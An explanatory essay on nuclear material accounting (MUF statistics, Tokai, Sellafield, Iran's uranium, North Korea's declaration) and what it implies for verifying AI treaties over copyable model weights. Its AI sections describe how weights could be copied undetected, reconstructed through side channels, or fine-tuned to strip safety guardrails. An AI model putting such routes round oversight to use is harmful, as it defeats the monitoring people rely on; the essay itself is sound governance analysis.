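# Nuclear Material Accounting and the Verification of Copyable AI Models

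## What conservation of mass gives inspectors, and why model weights differ

Nuclear material accounting measures and records the uranium and plutonium at a site, so that the records show a shortfall if anyone removes some for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has relied on it for more than fifty years. More recently, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for artificial intelligence, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

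Copying a trained AI model leaves the original computer file unchanged, whereas plutonium taken from a store is no longer there. Inspectors of an AI treaty would therefore have to do without much of the help that nuclear inspectors get from physics, and the question is what could replace it.

### Fissile material and the balance

Even a slow neutron can split a fissile atom, and the neutrons released can split more. The two kinds of fissile atom that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich it, which means raising that share. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms sets the threshold for high enriched uranium at 20% uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when the much more common uranium-238 captures neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can then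 separate it from the spent fuel.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining fissile material as the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling one. The material is also rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track. But civil nuclear power uses much the same material, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can be rearranged to enrich it for weapons. Inspectors therefore track the material, because finding a centrifuge proves little.

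The IAEA does this through inspections and accounting, which are together called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The template for their agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Safeguards aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection, according to the IAEA's own short account, but they cannot provide absolute certainty.

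The glossary defines diversion under these agreements as a state's removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Missing material is therefore reason enough for an alarm, even if an inspector hasn't found a bomb or the workshop where someone is building one.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the basic principle of nuclear material accounting as a comparison of the records of what should be on site with a measured inventory. The expected amount is the stock at the last count, plus what came in, minus what went out. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos training manual, bases the whole method on the fact that stocks and flows "must conserve mass". Reactors turn some uranium into plutonium and burn some of both, but physicists can calculate those changes and accountants can enter them in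 the records. Measurements carry errors, so a plant that handles powders and liquids never balances to the gram, and somebody has to decide how large a gap is cause for concern.

Conservation of mass also lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an accurate count stays useful for years. If a can of plutonium oxide held the right amount in March and its seal is intact in September, inspectors can take the contents as unchanged without opening it, because plutonium cannot leave a closed can.

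### Weights, checkpoints, training and inference

Current AI models are very large networks of simple arithmetic operations. A model's weights are the numbers in its network, often hundreds of billions of them, and they determine what the model does with any input. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights, run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly after each batch so that the outputs improve. They save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. They usually then do some post-training, a further and typically cheaper round that changes how the model behaves or what it is good at. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

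Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the hardware for training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work. The trained model then runs on a single cluster of only a few. If "a few" means eight, the chips that trained the model could run between 1,250 and 12,500 copies at once. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone may download, take up about 1 terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Private models may have larger files, but the drives needed to hold ten times as much data would still fit in a briefcase.

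Copying a model has no close equivalent in the nuclear world. Each additional copy, even the thousandth, takes only a drive and some hours of data transfer, while a second kilogram of plutonium takes roughly as much reactor time and reprocessing as the first.

Legitimate training also makes copies of the weights. Training at this scale spreads the work across many groups of chips, and developers commonly give each group its own copy of the weights and its own share of the data, then combine the adjustments. Barnett points out that an ordinary run therefore leaves many instances of the weights on different hardware, along with numerous checkpoints. An accountant who started tracking a model on the day its training ended would already have many legitimate copies to record.

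### Four uses of conservation

Conservation of mass helps nuclear inspectors in at least four ways: diverting material leaves a shortfall, an owner who transfers an item no longer has it, inspectors can confirm destruction, and making more material requires visible inputs.

In a store of sealed, countable items, the books and the physical count should match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. The evidence of a shortfall also lasts, so an inspector can discover in June that a fuel assembly taken in January is missing, even if the inspector was not at the site then.

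Model weights give no such evidence. An inspector who finds the declared model on the declared server learns that it is there, but not whether copies exist elsewhere. An unbroken seal on the server room helps less than one on a can of nuclear material, because someone may have copied the weights before the seal was fitted, or over a network afterwards. A monitor could try to record every reading of the file, but it would have to detect copying as it happens, whereas a nuclear inspector can check later for missing material. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs would settle whether copies exist. An attacker might reconstruct weights from side channels, which are physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer, who controls the machines, would find this much easier than any outsider.

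The IAEA checks transfers in a similar way. When one site ships uranium to another, the agency compares the sender's report with the receiver's. If the sender lists 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, the sites have to explain the difference. If a state exports the material and the recipient takes responsibility for it, the exporting state's safeguards on that material end. This is safe because the exporter no longer has it.

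A company that gives its model to another company, or to an international custodian, still has the model. If a treaty required each party to surrender its most dangerous systems to a common vault, handing over warheads would disarm the parties, but handing over weights would only add one more holder unless the parties also deleted every copy they kept. Sharing within a small group is no easier to police. Barnett allows that authorities might step in to stop further spread, but thinks it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had copied the weights again.

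Verifying destruction fails for the same reason. The IAEA can release nuclear material from safeguards once it determines that the material has been used up, is too dilute to matter, or can't practically be recovered. That finding concerns particular kilograms, and kilograms that went into a reactor or a waste drum are not also in a warehouse. An inspector can watch a technician wipe a disk, but that doesn't establish that the disk held the last copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

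Inspectors cannot account for model weights by looking for shortfalls, tracking transfers or confirming destruction, because these methods all depend on a thing being in only one place at a time, and weights can be copied.

Because mass is conserved, new plutonium has to be made from uranium in a reactor and then separated in a reprocessing plant, and new enriched uranium has to come from a larger amount of ordinary uranium and a hall of centrifuges. These materials and facilities are bulky and leave traces. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders is relatively easy to notice, and Baker writes that enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance.

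Something visible is still found only if somebody looks. A material balance covers only recorded material, and in the years before 1991 Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret programme, housed partly in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency has investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four states, and Baker finds that in three of them it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence services. This was always the weakest of the four uses for nuclear inspectors, and it is the only one that carries over to AI at all.

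It carries over because frontier training also needs large physical infrastructure. The vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few big data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. To train a new frontier model from scratch, a government has to assemble, power and run thousands of those chips, and other governments have some chance of noticing each of these steps.

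The chance shrinks as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a run of the same length on the same chips, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high estimate. The amount of plutonium in a bomb is not falling at a comparable rate.

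The signal stops when training ends. Making another copy then takes only storage and a connection, and running it takes a handful of chips, too few for a satellite to detect. Changing the model also takes few resources. Klyman and Piliero observe that anyone with access to a model can remove its safety guardrails by fine-tuning, a light form of post-training, so a dangerous variant needn't involve a second large run. Heavy use is a partial exception, because running thousands of copies, or letting one model work on a problem for a very long time, still takes a lot of hardware, which may sit in data centres that inspectors already watch. This need for hardware limits how much a holder can do with the weights, but inspectors learn little from it about who has them.

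Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because containing one afterwards would require monitoring even small clusters. This follows fairly directly if a single copy in the wrong hands is intolerable, but the case is weaker if the worry is large-scale use. Barnett also notes that the sharp line between training and inference reflects how developers build AI today and may blur.

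### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn think applying the non-proliferation framework to AI does more harm than good. They see the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. For bombs, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China in bulk, rival manufacturers will catch up, and better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Finished models are software, which companies have commercial reasons to distribute widely. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually, so there is no obvious point at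 which a state "has" it. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Baker describes the paper's conclusion as qualified optimism. Baker considers the objections that nuclear negotiators faced, such as fear of espionage, cost and missing legal authority, and judges that, with preparation, most of their AI counterparts would be no worse than problems states have already managed. That preparation is substantial, because someone has to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they can later extend. The conclusion applies only to rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on technical work that was still unfinished in 2023.

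These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different questions. Horowitz and Kahn ask whether controlling an input can keep AI from spreading, and whether that is a sensible policy goal. Baker asks whether states that had already agreed on a rule about large training runs could verify each other's compliance. Someone could accept both answers, since a verified limit on the largest runs might be workable even while slightly older models circulate freely.

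Baker disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn about chips. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear raw materials as finite and geographically concentrated, and the present hold of a few firms on chipmaking as temporary. Baker describes the supply chain for high-end chips as highly concentrated, and uranium sources and nuclear facilities as comparatively scattered. Baker seems to be right about the present state of the industry, and Barnett describes it similarly. Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger point about how long the concentration will last, since Barnett too expects chips to spread unless governments intervene.

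Another advantage of Baker's approach is that chips are physical objects, so inspectors can account for them in a way they can't for weights. Moving a chip out of a warehouse leaves one fewer there, and an inspector who watches a chip being shredded knows it is gone. But this method tracks hardware rather than models, so a state could pass every inspection of its large data centres while keeping, on a drive in a safe, a model it finished training the year before the treaty began.

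## Balancing the books on plutonium and uranium: Tokai, Sellafield and Iran

Nuclear accountants reduce a possible loss to a single number. This is the material unaccounted for, or MUF: the gap between the books and the measured stock in one area of a plant, typically over a year. The IAEA calculates it from four quantities:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts cover every increase, including plutonium that forms in a reactor, and shipments cover every decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. Its books then show 600 kg. If the staff measure 580 kg, MUF is 20 kg. MUF is negative if they measure more than the books show.

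MUF should be zero only for countable items such as whole fuel assemblies. At plants that handle liquids and powders, measurement error can produce a nonzero MUF even when nothing is missing. To work out how much plutonium is in a tank, staff measure the volume of liquid, take a sample and analyse it, and each step adds some error. Random error scatters on both sides of the true value, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. There is also systematic error. For example, a wrongly calibrated tank shifts every reading in the same direction, and repeating the measurement doesn't correct this.

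Some plutonium and uranium also stays in the plant, where it settles in pipes and filters and coats the walls of vessels. This hold-up is hard to measure, and operators mostly estimate it from models of the equipment. They may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

Accountants combine all these errors into one figure, the standard deviation of MUF, which they call sigma-MUF. An honest operator's MUF should fall within one sigma of zero about two-thirds of the time, and within two sigma about 95% of the time. The IAEA's benchmark for sigma is 0.2% of the material for an enrichment plant, 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1% for one that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for a separate store of nuclear waste.

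### How much, and how soon

Judging a MUF of 20 kg requires a threshold for how much missing plutonium would matter. The IAEA's unit for this is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium, so 50 kg of uranium enriched to 50% makes one significant quantity. Significant quantities allow for the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing and machining, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

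The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long a state would need to use the material it took. For each kind of material, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is the time needed to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built every workshop it needs, practised with a harmless substitute, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

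From these times the IAEA derives its timeliness goals, its targets for the longest time that may pass before inspectors detect a diversion.

| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds not mixed with fission products | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
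| The same, inside spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Most of the goals equal or slightly exceed the longest conversion time in the range. For metal, the goal is at least three times the conversion time. Under the IAEA's own assumptions, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts for a bomb before the next inspection was due. The goals are better understood as a way of deciding how often to inspect. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the agency's governing board, describes them as performance targets for the frequency and intensity of checks.

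The two standards correspond to two ways of diverting material. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once, and inspectors look for this with checks during the year. In a protracted diversion, it takes a little at a time until the total reaches a significant quantity, which inspectors hope to detect when they close the annual balance.

### What a 1% error can hide

A large reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and just meets the 1% benchmark has a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

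Inspectors start by assuming that nothing is missing and set an alarm level that measurement error alone will rarely exceed. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of balances, the normal distribution puts that level at 1.645 sigma, or about 132 kg. If someone had taken 132 kg, inspectors would notice only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be 1.645 sigma above the alarm level, or about 3.3 sigma in total. That is 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities.

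A thief who took only 8 kg would set off this alarm about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% of the time it goes off when nobody takes anything. The annual balance of a plant this size is therefore almost useless on its own for detecting a theft of 8 kg, the amount that safeguards exist to detect.

A lower alarm level would catch more thefts but also accuse more honest operators. The IAEA instead generally keeps the false-alarm probability small, at 1% for example, to limit the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate. At 1%, the alarm level for the same plant rises to 186 kg, and a loss has to reach about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities, before inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing it.

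A state that understands these statistics can exploit them. It can remove plutonium, leave the loss in the books and blame measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. It can also adjust the balance by overstating how much went out as waste, which is tempting because waste is so hard to measure. Or it can falsify the stock by listing a container as full after emptying it. The books then balance, and only an inspector who measures that container will discover the loss.

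Inspectors can't measure every container, so they take random samples. Suppose a vault holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D the number a thief would have to tamper with, and β the chance of missing the theft that inspectors are willing to accept. For a 10% chance of missing it they have to check 44 of the 100 cans, and for a 50% chance, 16.

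The formula assumes that an inspector who picks an empty can will always recognise it. A thief might instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. Almost any sample would then include a can with some plutonium missing, but the inspector would need an instrument accurate enough to detect a 5% loss. Sampling is still far stronger for a vault of cans than the annual balance is for a plant full of liquid, because an inspector can check each can separately against its declared weight.

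### Smaller balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to balance the books more often. If the same plant did this every month, about 667 kg would pass through in each period, and a 1% error would be 6.7 kg. On the 5% and 95% standard, inspectors would then catch a loss of about 22 kg within the month it happened, compared with 263 kg within the year. This calculation is simplified because it ignores the error in measuring what is still inside the pipes and tanks, which doesn't shrink with more frequent balances.

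Frequent balances also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a plant that has diverted no material runs twelve separate tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one alarm. With a 1% rate, the chance is 11%.

Monthly balances are less effective against a thief who steals slowly. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes only about 670 grams a month, a tenth of the monthly sigma. The accountants can add up the monthly MUFs to look for a drift. If each month's errors are independent, the sum has a sigma of only 23 kg. But if most of the error comes from one badly calibrated tank, the error has the same sign every month, and the yearly sum is as uncertain as before, with a sigma close to 80 kg.

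Seals and cameras don't measure the material. A seal shows only whether someone has tampered with it. If it is intact, inspectors can keep an old measurement instead of repeating it and adding a new error. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. When an annual inspection falls while the core is closed, the IAEA accepts the fuel inside under the seal from the previous check, then looks at the fuel directly the next time the operators open the reactor.

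Cameras help inspectors monitor plants that can't be sealed. Plutonium leaving a processing hall must pass through a door, hatch or pipe, and recordings of these exits may reveal movements much too small to stand out in MUF. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or high enriched uranium, IAEA inspectors may also be present continuously to watch important operations and record measurements as staff take them. The agency calls the resulting unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the record has a gap, it loses much of its value and inspectors must measure the material again.

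### Tokai's missing 206 kilograms

In January 2003 Japanese officials announced a plutonium shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant, about 100 km north of Tokyo. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since it began work in 1977, and Dawn reported that this was 206 kg less than the original estimate for the spent fuel. The shortfall was enough for 25 bombs at 8 kg each.

The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what a recipient measures, added up over 25 years. It was not a MUF, although newspapers described the plutonium as unaccounted for. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a status report by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, on improvements to the accounting at Tokai, explains how the difference arose. The senders were nuclear power stations. Plutonium is hard to measure inside an intact spent fuel rod, so the stations had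 calculated the amount with computer programs that model how fuel burns in a reactor. Tokai made the first measurement after chopping up and dissolving the fuel.

A working group of the Japanese government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced the gap to several causes. The programs had errors, so some of the plutonium may never have existed. Some had decayed while the fuel was in storage, and nobody had deducted it. Some had stuck to the chopped-up metal tubes that once held the fuel and was discarded with them before Tokai's staff could measure it, and the staff had underestimated how much was lost this way.

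In April 2003, after the IAEA had reviewed the corrections, the ministry put the discrepancy at 59 kg. It blamed a computational error for the higher figure and said there was no fear that anyone had taken plutonium out of the plant, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). In January, the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had also said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted nuclear material, UN News reported in *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had been inspecting Tokai since 1977, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid waste that the plant had pumped into storage tanks.

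The explanation is fairly convincing, because the causes are ordinary, inspectors could check several of them, and 59 kg is less than 1% of the plutonium that went through the plant. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. Spread over 25 years, it comes to about 2.4 kg a year, and no material balance at a plant like Tokai could exclude a theft on that scale. The IAEA and the ministry therefore have to base their confidence mainly on other evidence, such as the inspectors' own measurements and their long presence at the site.

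Tokai had already provided an example of hold-up. In May 1994, after criticism from an American group, officials admitted that 154 pounds (70 kg) of previously unaccounted-for plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. A spokesman for the operator said the company had never expected so much to stick in the production line, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) in Nuclear Monitor, which is published by an anti-nuclear campaign group. The plutonium had been in the building all along. Nobody could have known this from the MUF alone, since plutonium dust in a glove box reduces the measured stock by as much as the same quantity of stolen plutonium would.

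### A real loss at Sellafield

At Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England, the accountants found a real loss. The site's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved spent fuel in hot nitric acid and piped the liquid to tanks where staff measured the uranium and plutonium. In 2004 a pipe at one of these tanks began to fail. By the time anyone confirmed the leak in April 2005, some 83 cubic metres of liquid had run onto the steel floor of a heavily shielded cell that people could not enter. The leaked liquid contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

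The nuclear accounting staff noticed that less material was reaching the measuring tanks than the incoming fuel should have contained. Because of this discrepancy, the operator sent a camera into the cell and found the pool. The operator's inquiry found that people running the plant had missed earlier signs of the leak.

Material accounting, which relies on conservation of mass, did reveal the leak, but slowly. Nobody had planned the leak or tried to hide it, and the material hadn't left the building. Although it amounted to 20 significant quantities of plutonium, detection took most of a year, against a timeliness goal of three months for plutonium in irradiated material. A material balance reveals a loss only after enough has gone missing to stand out from the usual error and someone has taken the discrepancy seriously.

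Sellafield staff had reason to be used to discrepancies. In early 2005, while the leak was still undiscovered, the press reported with alarm that a separate 29.6 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at the site. The British authorities attributed the figure to normal measurement uncertainty and said there was no evidence of a real loss. They were probably right, since at the 1% benchmark 29.6 kg is one standard deviation for a plant handling about 3 tonnes. But an operator who explains away harmless discrepancies every year may be slower to accept that one reflects a real loss.

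### Iran's uranium since June 2025

The most serious accounting failure of recent years, in Iran, had almost nothing to do with measurement error. By June 2025 Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, a short step from 60%.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the stock of this uranium as 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the past operating records of its plants. Those 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's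 stockpile* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press that Iran could use the stock to build as many as ten bombs if it chose to, but that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded site. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

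The IAEA says it wrote to Iran on 30 July to remind it that the timeliness goal for high enriched uranium was one month and that a check of the stock was overdue. Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void in November. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

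Inspectors were left with satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026 around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying or how many cylinders remained underground. The IAEA asked to inspect the complex. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency once more stopped its work in Iran.

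In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But the agency could not conduct any inspections in Iran during the next reporting period, according to a September statement to its board from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

In mid-November the stock was still unaccounted for. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the bombing had not damaged. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and had not told the agency what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the board that the agency had lacked continuity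 of knowledge for a year and a half, and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

The agency knows the opening stock in the MUF equation very well but none of the other three terms, because Iran has not reported what it has added or removed and nobody has measured what is left. Inspectors therefore cannot calculate a MUF. The IAEA has told Iran that without reports and access it would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion, which is much weaker than finding that Iran has diverted material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60% stock probably survived the 2025 strikes, and it may simply still be in the tunnels.

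Uranium, unlike a file of model weights, cannot be copied, so the old measurement still limits how much Iran could have taken from the declared stock. Iran could have hidden at most 440.9 kg of the 60% enriched uranium that existed on 13 June 2025, however many hiding places it used.

This limit may be too low, because Iran may have made more. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 without creating any, so counting the uranium-235 in the rest of the declared stock gives a higher limit. In June 2025 Iran also had, in the gaseous form that centrifuges use, 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 20%, 6,024.4 kg enriched to as much as 5% and 2,391.1 kg enriched to as much as 2%. Together with the 60% uranium, this material contains at most about 650 kg of uranium-235. Recovering all of it, which no enrichment plant can do, would give Iran 26 significant quantities of high enriched uranium. This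 total excludes another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms, any natural uranium that Iran could feed into centrifuges, and anything it never declared.

It is unclear whether Iran has a working enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a confidential report of November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The wider ceiling therefore can't yet be dismissed.

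If inspectors return, they can weigh the surviving cylinders, analyse the gas and subtract the result from 440.9 kg. The difference may still not be zero. Bombs don't destroy uranium, but they can burst a cylinder and scatter its contents through a collapsed tunnel, where nobody could measure them well. Iran could then claim that uranium it had moved elsewhere was lost in the rubble. For now, governments know roughly how much uranium could be missing, but they don't know whether any is missing or where it might be.

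## Checking a country's first declaration: South Africa and North Korea

When a country first puts all its nuclear material under safeguards, inspectors have only the country's word for the opening stock. This is the reverse of the problem in Iran, where they have a reliable opening stock but no later figures. Suppose a state owns 50 kg of plutonium, hides 8 kg and declares 42 kg. If it then accounts honestly for the 42 kg, every later balance will close to within measurement error, because the hidden 8 kg was never in the accounts. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have the same difficulty with models that members had trained before joining.

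Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The declaration lists the nuclear material the state held on the last day of that month, except material at the earliest stages of processing, such as uranium ore concentrate. South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the country submitted its declaration on 30 October, the last day allowed.

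Inspectors have to check that the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. They can check correctness by weighing and sampling the listed items. Completeness is harder to check because they can't weigh or sample material that isn't listed. Instead, they have to estimate how much material the country has ever made, subtract what it used or lost, and compare the result with the declaration. For this they need to know what the country did before the declaration, but states have no legal obligation to give details of their past activities, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024).

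### Dust and waste at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It submitted its declaration on 4 May. Its officials said that technicians at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, had separated plutonium in a single processing run in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor there. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the amount at about 100 grams, and Göttsche puts it at 84 grams. Both figures are little more than 1% of a significant quantity.

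IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where staff had handled the purified plutonium. Laboratories used the wipes to determine when the plutonium had been purified. Plutonium from a reactor includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate.

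Each of these americium-241 atoms was once a plutonium-241 atom. If a sample has R atoms of americium-241 for every atom of plutonium-241, it therefore started with 1 + R atoms of plutonium-241 for each one left. The time since separation is

t = 14.3 years × log₂(1 + R)

After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. Americium-241 also decays, but too slowly to matter over a few years.

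Because the calculation uses a ratio, a speck of dust gives the same date as a kilogram would. An operator who takes the plutonium away doesn't change the date of the dust left behind. But dust from several campaigns can mix, and the calculation then gives an average of their dates.

Albright reports that the glove-box samples pointed to distinct campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If technicians had purified the 1990 plutonium a second time, they would have removed its americium again, which might explain the 1991 date but not the 1989 one.

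The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing is chemical and doesn't separate isotopes of the same element, so the extracted plutonium and the traces left in the waste should contain the same proportion of plutonium-240. Göttsche gives the proportion as 2.4% in the plutonium that North Korea presented and about 2.25% in the waste. Some of the waste must therefore have come from other fuel, with less plutonium-240.

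Inspectors could not tell from the difference how much other fuel there had been. Suppose, for simplicity, that every batch lost the same small share of its plutonium to the waste. If the undeclared plutonium was 2.0% plutonium-240, processing about 50 grams of it alongside the declared 84 grams would leave waste plutonium that was 2.25% plutonium-240. If the undeclared plutonium was 2.24% plutonium-240, it would take about 1.3 kg to produce the same result.

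In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Its inspectors thought North Korea might have either reprocessed more fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or removed more fuel from the small reactor at Yongbyon, which could have yielded several kilograms.

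North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment that separated a few grams of plutonium had mixed with the newer waste. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. That seems right, since old waste could change the contents of a tank but would not explain why plutonium dated 1989 was in a glove box.

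### Refused access, and the reactor core

More waste samples might have settled the amount. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon, camouflaged shortly before inspections began. At one, earth and landscaping covered a concrete structure. At the other, soil piled around a two-storey building had turned its lower floor into a basement, and earlier pictures showed trenches, possibly for pipes, between the building and the reprocessing plant.

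Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992, before they received the satellite information, and had seen only one storey. When they asked to return and take samples below ground, North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence.

On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. The board found that North Korea was refusing access and that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted, but it did not find that any had been. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect.

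The fuel in the reactor could help test North Korea's declaration. North Korea said almost all of the fuel it had loaded in 1986 was still inside. If it had secretly replaced much of this fuel, the newer rods would have absorbed fewer neutrons than their declared age implied. The number of neutrons a rod absorbs also depends on its position in the reactor, so the IAEA wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions and measure them.

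In May 1994 North Korea began emptying the reactor without agreeing to this. It offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond instead, but the inspectors refused because they would not know where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the agency's ability to determine past diversion had been "seriously eroded". Inspectors could still watch the rods in the pond, but the rods were no longer much use for checking the declaration.

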